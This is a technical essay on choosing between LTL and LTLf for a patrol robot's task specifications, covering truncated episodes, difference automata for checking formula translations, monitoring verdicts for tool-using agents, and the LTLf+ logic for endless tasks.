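A designer can find the mismatches in the patrol robot's tasks before training by using ordinary logic tools and asking whoever wrote the instruction a few questions. The tests below are correct by the definitions of the two logics, but there appears to be no study of the whole procedure on a real project.

1. Write down what ends an episode, and whether that end is termination or truncation. The robot may end it with a "done" action, the task may end by itself (a shift finishes at six in the morning), or an experimenter may impose a time limit. The time limit is truncation, and the other two are termination.
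2. Record the logic with the formula. For LTLf, also record whether plain X means strong or weak next.
3. Test the formula in both logics. Check whether any finite trace and any infinite trace can satisfy it, given known facts such as the floor plan, and apply the insensitivity test.
4. List the shortest traces on which the two readings disagree, and ask the author of the instruction how each should count. If there are none, ask about a robot that stops while life in the building goes on.
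5. Choose a repair that matches the answers, then repeat steps 3 and 4 on the new formula.

The record takes a few lines. For the alarm task it might look like this:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Formula | G(alarm → F reset) |
| Logic | LTL |
| The real task ends | Never |
| A training episode ends | After 1,000 steps (truncation), or when the robot chooses "done" (termination) |

The last two rows conflict, because a robot with an endless task has no use for a "done" action. The designer can see this without running any tool.

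### The patrol robot's four formulas

Suppose the owner wants a patrol and the designer hasn't yet chosen a logic. All four formulas are satisfiable on infinite traces. The last column compares the LTLf value of a finite trace with the LTL value of the same trace padded with "end".

| Formula | Can a finite trace satisfy it? | Insensitive? | Shortest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GF A | yes | no | {A} |
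| GF A ∧ GF B, rooms disjoint | no | yes | none |
| G lamp | yes | no | {lamp} |
| G(alarm → F reset) | yes | yes | none |

For GF A, the designer can ask the owner whether a robot that drives to room A once and shuts down there for good has kept visiting room A. If the owner says no, LTLf is the wrong logic. If the owner says yes, the instruction probably meant "finish in room A", and the designer should write a formula that expresses this explicitly.

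The second formula passes the insensitivity test and produces no traces to ask about, so a designer who ran only those tests would think it harmless. The satisfiability check finds the problem. It is then useful to ask the owner whether the robot could ever stop with the job complete. An answer such as "after three rounds" adds a requirement that the formula lacked.

For G lamp, the trace {lamp} describes a robot that shuts down after one step, along with its lamp. The owner may well accept this, since a switched-off robot needs no lamp. LTLf is then the right reading, but the task must also specify how much the robot has to patrol.

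The alarm formula passes every test in the table, but padding leaves out any alarm that goes off after the robot has stopped. The designer has to ask about that case directly: "The robot resets one alarm and shuts down. An hour later another alarm goes off and nobody resets it. Is that acceptable?" If the answer is no, the task is ongoing.

A program can find the disagreements by trying every short trace, as long as it builds the traces from only the propositions in the formula. There are 14 traces of up to three steps with one proposition, 84 with two, and 33,824 with all five of the robot's propositions.

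### Difference automata

Comparing automata avoids this enumeration. Saha and colleagues use the idea in NeuroSTAR to choose among several translations of one English sentence:

1. Four generators each write an LTLf formula from the sentence and a list of permitted propositions. In the experiments these were two language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5, each at a low and a high setting for random variation.
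2. A program sends back formulas with syntax errors or unlisted propositions and converts the rest into DFAs.
3. For each candidate, it builds two difference automata. One accepts the traces that only this candidate accepts. The other accepts the traces that this candidate rejects and at least one other accepts.
4. From each difference automaton it picks up to five traces of at most five steps, chosen to cover as many of the automaton's arrows as possible.
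5. Language-model judges compare each trace with the English sentence and vote on whether the candidate should accept it.
6. The generators receive the verdicts, the reasons and all the candidates, and write new formulas. The process stops when at least three candidates need few corrections and the most central one is close to another, when all candidates are equivalent, or when the rounds run out.

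Suppose three generators translate the robot's rule "never be in room B right after an alarm" as G(alarm → ¬X B), and a fourth translates it as G(alarm → X ¬B). Only the fourth formula rejects the trace {alarm}. A judge who compares this trace with the rule should accept it, because the robot never enters room B. The fourth generator then receives the correction that its formula must accept traces that end on an alarm.

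Saha and colleagues report that NeuroSTAR translated 96.4% and 100% of the pairs correctly on two datasets, against 88.1% and 81.6% for AdaRule, the best earlier system. They had first removed sentences with both a strict and a loose reading from these datasets. Before the removal, NeuroSTAR was 3.1 points behind AdaRule on one of them. Prompting the same language models with five examples came within about three points of NeuroSTAR on both filtered datasets, so the comparison of automata and the feedback added little.

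All of these comparisons take place within LTLf. If the four generators all write GF A for "keep visiting room A", the difference automata are empty and NeuroSTAR accepts the formula in the first round. Saha and colleagues accept the risk that all generators agree on a wrong formula, because in their tests the models were much more likely to all be right than to all be wrong. But agreement gives little protection against a wrong choice of logic, since every generator targets LTLf from the start.

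Using the same idea across the two logics is an extension that Saha and colleagues do not test. It compares one formula with itself:

1. Build the DFA for the formula in LTLf.
2. Build a Büchi automaton for the formula in LTL. Make a state final if the automaton, starting there, accepts an endless series of "end" steps. Read as a finite automaton, the result accepts exactly the traces whose padding satisfies the formula.
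3. Make the second automaton deterministic and subtract each automaton from the other. The shortest traces that remain are the ones to show the author.

For G lamp, the first automaton accepts every trace in which the lamp is on throughout, and the second accepts none. The shortest trace on which they disagree is therefore {lamp}, a single step with the lamp on. For the alarm formula, the two automata accept exactly the same traces.

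People can also judge single traces more easily than formulas. Saha and colleagues applied NeuroSTAR to sections of Virginia's driving code that average 273 words. They found comparing the formulas with the text slow and difficult, so they gave human raters the shortest trace that violated each formula instead. For 89 of 106 sections, a majority agreed that the trace broke the law. This check can expose a wrong formula, though one trace is not enough to establish that the whole formula is right.

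The rater also has to know whether the drive ended or only the recording did. One of these formulas requires a driver to eventually stop at the roadside when an emergency vehicle approaches. The shortest trace that violates it has a single step, in which the emergency vehicle is approaching and the car has not yet stopped at the roadside. The driver never pulled over if the drive ended at that step, but may have done so a moment later if only the recording ended.

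### Repairs and their costs

**Weak next** repairs formulas that accidentally forbid a trace from ending at a particular point. The robot's rule becomes G(alarm → WX ¬B), which no longer requires a step after the last alarm. In part of their translation from LTL, Weinhuber and colleagues use a mechanical rule to choose between strong and weak next, once negation appears only before propositions. Ignoring other "next" operators, a "next" becomes strong if its closest enclosing temporal operator is F or U, and weak if it is G or R. The opposite choices can be useless because F WX p is true on every finite trace and G X p is false on every one.

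This rule is only a default repair for finite tasks. For the blinking lamp, it gives the all-weak formula, which accepts a one-step trace, so someone still has to check the last step.

**A last-step condition** is the better choice when the designer cares about where the run ends. On finite traces, F(last ∧ A) means the same as GF A. An LTL tool accepts GF A but gives it a different meaning without warning. If the tool expands *last* into ¬X true instead of treating it as an ordinary proposition, it finds F(last ∧ A) unsatisfiable, which alerts the designer to the mismatch.

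**A deadline** replaces "eventually" with a number of steps. The following formula gives the robot two steps after each alarm:

G(alarm → reset ∨ X reset ∨ XX reset)

With a time limit on the reset, a missed deadline makes the formula false in LTL too, so only the most recent alarms remain undecided. With strong next, an alarm at the last step still needs a reset at that same step. Replacing each X with WX removes the need for a reset when an alarm's deadline falls after the end of the trace. The owner has to choose the deadline, and a deadline of k steps needs k + 1 alternatives in the formula. Adding a deadline also changes the task, because the original LTL formula allows any finite delay.

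**An "alive" proposition** lets a designer keep the LTLf meaning in a tool that accepts only LTL. Spot's conversion works this way. For GF A, the full LTL formula is

alive ∧ (alive U G ¬alive) ∧ G(¬alive ∨ F(A ∧ alive))

The first part makes *alive* true at the start of the trace, and the second makes it later become false and stay false. The third is the translated task. If the designer leaves out the second part, the tool can keep *alive* true forever, and the third part then means GF A in LTL again.

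The conversion preserves the formula's meaning but does not determine whether the robot or the environment controls *alive*, so someone also has to decide that. If the robot controls it, the robot can visit room A and end the trace there. If the environment controls it and can end the trace at any step, the robot can guarantee success only by being in room A at every step.

**A minimum amount of work** addresses early stopping. The designer can disable "done" for a number of steps or put the requirement in the formula. In LTLf, XXX true requires at least four steps, and the following formula requires three separate visits to room A:

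F(A ∧ F(¬A ∧ F(A ∧ F(¬A ∧ F A))))

The conditions ¬A matter because without them, a single step in room A would count as all three visits.

With this repair, the robot tends to do only the minimum amount of work. If the lamp robot has to work 50 more steps before it can stop, its best policy is to stop after exactly 50. A higher minimum also makes the first reward harder to reach in training. If the real robot has no reason to end its own patrol, removing the "done" action is simpler. A time limit then ends every episode, and the designer has to decide how to score an unfinished trace.

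### Verdicts on truncated episodes

LTLf treats a finite trace as complete. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, contrast complete traces with partial ones, which are the beginnings of longer runs. A truncated episode leaves a partial trace.

Three-valued LTL is made for partial traces and gives "undecided" on every trace that is neither a good nor a bad prefix. No finite trace is a good or bad prefix for the alarm formula, so the formula is undecided on every finite trace, whether or not an alarm is pending.

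A program cannot compute these verdicts from only the verdicts on a formula's parts. After one step of a patrol, X lamp, X ¬lamp and X A are all undecided. "X lamp or X A" is undecided too, but "X lamp or X ¬lamp" is true because one of its parts must hold. Amjad and colleagues solve this by giving each part the set of traces that settle it instead of a single verdict.

They also prove that progression gives the same verdicts if the program simplifies formulas well enough. In the example, progression leaves "lamp or ¬lamp". A program that doesn't simplify this to "true" would let the episode continue and withhold the reward.

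Three-valued LTL does not distinguish a robot with a pending alarm from one with none. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, use four values that do. They assume that the run will end at some unknown later step, and they combine the current LTLf value with whether it can still change:

- Temporarily true: the formula is true now, but some continuation makes it false.
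- Temporarily false: it is false now, but some continuation makes it true.
- Permanently true or permanently false: no continuation changes the value.

A single DFA is enough to compute all four values. For each state, a program checks whether it is accepting and whether it can reach a state of the other kind. In the alarm automaton, *clear* is temporarily true and *pending* is temporarily false. When the run really ends, the current value becomes final. A shift that terminates with an alarm pending has violated the formula, but if the episode is only truncated at that point, the formula stays temporarily false.

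The four-valued system assumes that the run will end. If rooms A and B are disjoint, "keep visiting A and B" is permanently false in that system from the start, because no finite continuation can satisfy it. In three-valued LTL, the task remains undecided for as long as the robot follows the floor plan.

Sometimes a designer has to report "true" or "false" for a truncated trace. The three conventions for doing so are usually called the weak, neutral and strong views. The neutral view is LTLf. For formulas with negation only before propositions, the weak view treats every proposition and its negation as true after the cut, which gives the robot the benefit of the doubt. The strong view treats both as false, so only what the robot has already secured counts.

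| Reading of G(alarm → F reset) | Alarm pending | No alarm pending |
|---|---|---|
| Weak view | true | true |
| Neutral view (LTLf) | false | true |
| Strong view | false | false |
| Three-valued LTL | undecided | undecided |
| Four-valued monitor | temporarily false | temporarily true |

The weak view is useful for checking whether the robot has broken a rule so far, and the strong view for checking whether the job is certainly done. Neither view is needed to set a final reward when training an endless patrol if the learner treats the time limit as truncation, because it then still counts the reward it expects after the cutoff.

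### Unfinished obligations in tool-using agents

The same choice arises for language-model agents that call software tools. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, check the agents' recorded calls against temporal rules. One of their examples requires a citation after every search:

G(search → F cite)

During a run, the program blocks a call only if the rule is already certain to fail. When a search has no citation yet, one may still follow, so the program postpones the verdict. Once the run is over, it evaluates the rule on the finite trace and counts a search that still has no citation as a violation, as under the neutral view.

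This is reasonable if the agent decided that it had finished. But a run can also end before the agent chooses to stop. The experiments limited the number of calls, and in a setting called "soft-block" the program ended a run after three violations of the same constraint. As defined, the compliance score depends only on the trace and the weighted constraints, so an unfinished obligation lowers it regardless of what ended the run.

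Soft-block gave the lowest average compliance for three of the seven models in the printed results, although the paper's text says four. For Kimi-K2.6, compliance was 0.831 without intervention, 0.724 with soft-block, and 0.891 in a milder setting that blocked bad calls with a warning and never ended the run. Elkoussy and Perez attribute the poor soft-block results to forced termination, which prevents recovery. The scoring may also contribute, because one heavily weighted constraint requires the full sequence of calls, so an agent stopped halfway through the sequence fails it even if it had made no mistake until then. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

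The printed definitions can also make an unfinished obligation look satisfied. The predicate for calling a tool is true at every step if the call occurs anywhere in the trace. If "search" and "cite" stand for this predicate, the trace "search, cite, search" satisfies the rule, although nothing follows the second search. To get the intended verdict, an implementer needs a predicate that checks only the current call.

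### LTLf+ for endless tasks

If the owner confirms that a task has no end, the designer can use LTL throughout or write the task in LTLf+. Each LTLf+ formula specifies how many prefixes of the endless run must satisfy an LTLf formula: some, all, infinitely many, or all but finitely many.

| Instruction | LTLf+ version |
|---|---|
| "Keep visiting room A" | Infinitely many prefixes satisfy F(last ∧ A) |
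| "Keep visiting A and B" | Infinitely many prefixes satisfy F(last ∧ A), and infinitely many satisfy F(last ∧ B) |
| "Keep the lamp on" | All prefixes satisfy G lamp |
| "Answer every alarm" | Infinitely many prefixes satisfy G(alarm → F reset) |

In the second row, different prefixes can satisfy the two conditions, so an alternating patrol succeeds. If the designer put both conditions on the same prefix, the robot would again have to be in two rooms at once. In the last row, a prefix satisfies the formula exactly when it leaves the alarm automaton in *clear*.

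The inventors of LTLf+ had proved that it can express everything LTL can, but they gave no translation. Weinhuber and colleagues supply the first one. It rewrites the LTL formula into a normal form and then translates each piece. A piece of the form GF p becomes "infinitely many prefixes satisfy F(tight(p))", where tight(p) is true of a stretch of the run if p becomes true exactly at the end of that stretch. For a single proposition,

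tight(A) = A ∧ (last ∨ ¬A) = A ∧ last

so GF A becomes the first row of the table.

The tightness condition prevents the translation from counting one success repeatedly. For example, GF(A ∧ X B) means "again and again, go straight from room A to room B". Suppose the robot does this once and then stays in the corridor. Every later prefix contains that move, so infinitely many prefixes satisfy F(A ∧ X B), even though the run violates GF(A ∧ X B). The tight version is true only of prefixes whose last two steps are A and then B, and this run has only one such prefix.

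LTLf+ helps with the mismatch because each formula specifies how many prefixes must meet a condition. A reader cannot mistake "infinitely many prefixes end in room A" for an instruction to visit it once. Translating an LTL formula into LTLf+ can make it exponentially longer, but the worst-case complexity of converting LTL to a deterministic automaton is doubly exponential with or without this step. Weinhuber and colleagues have implemented the translation on top of Spot but leave its practical use to future work. LTLf+ also does not determine the reward. Rewarding every prefix that ends in room A creates the same bias towards early visits that arises with a Büchi automaton.

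### Will users maintain the annotations?

All of this assumes that people record the logic and the kind of ending and keep the record up to date, but they may not. The person who adds a time limit is often not the person who wrote the formula, and a record that still reads "never ends" is misleading once someone has added a "done" action. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge a similar burden, since domain experts would have to write their constraints in deployment. The paper does not study the effects of wrong constraints.

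Software can do part of this work. A translator is built to produce formulas in a particular logic, so it can save the logic's name with each formula. A training program can compare this record with the environment's settings and exit before training if an "endless" task has a "done" action, or if the code treats that task's time limit as termination. Once built, these checks require no extra effort from users.

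The designer can also keep the author's answers as tests. For GF A, the designer can store the trace {A}, the note "the robot then shuts down", and the verdict "not satisfied". If someone later compiles the formula as LTLf, the test fails, even if nobody remembers why the choice of logic mattered. For "keep visiting A and B", the test has to be an infinite run, which the designer can store as the loop {A}, {B} repeated forever, with the verdict "satisfied". A DFA can neither accept nor reject an infinite run, so this test also detects a compiler built for finite traces.

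The owner still has to answer the questions, and answer them again if the task changes. For a single short experiment, the only question worth asking may be how the run ends. The full record is worth keeping for a formula that several teams reuse, because the people who compile the formula later may be unable to ask its author.
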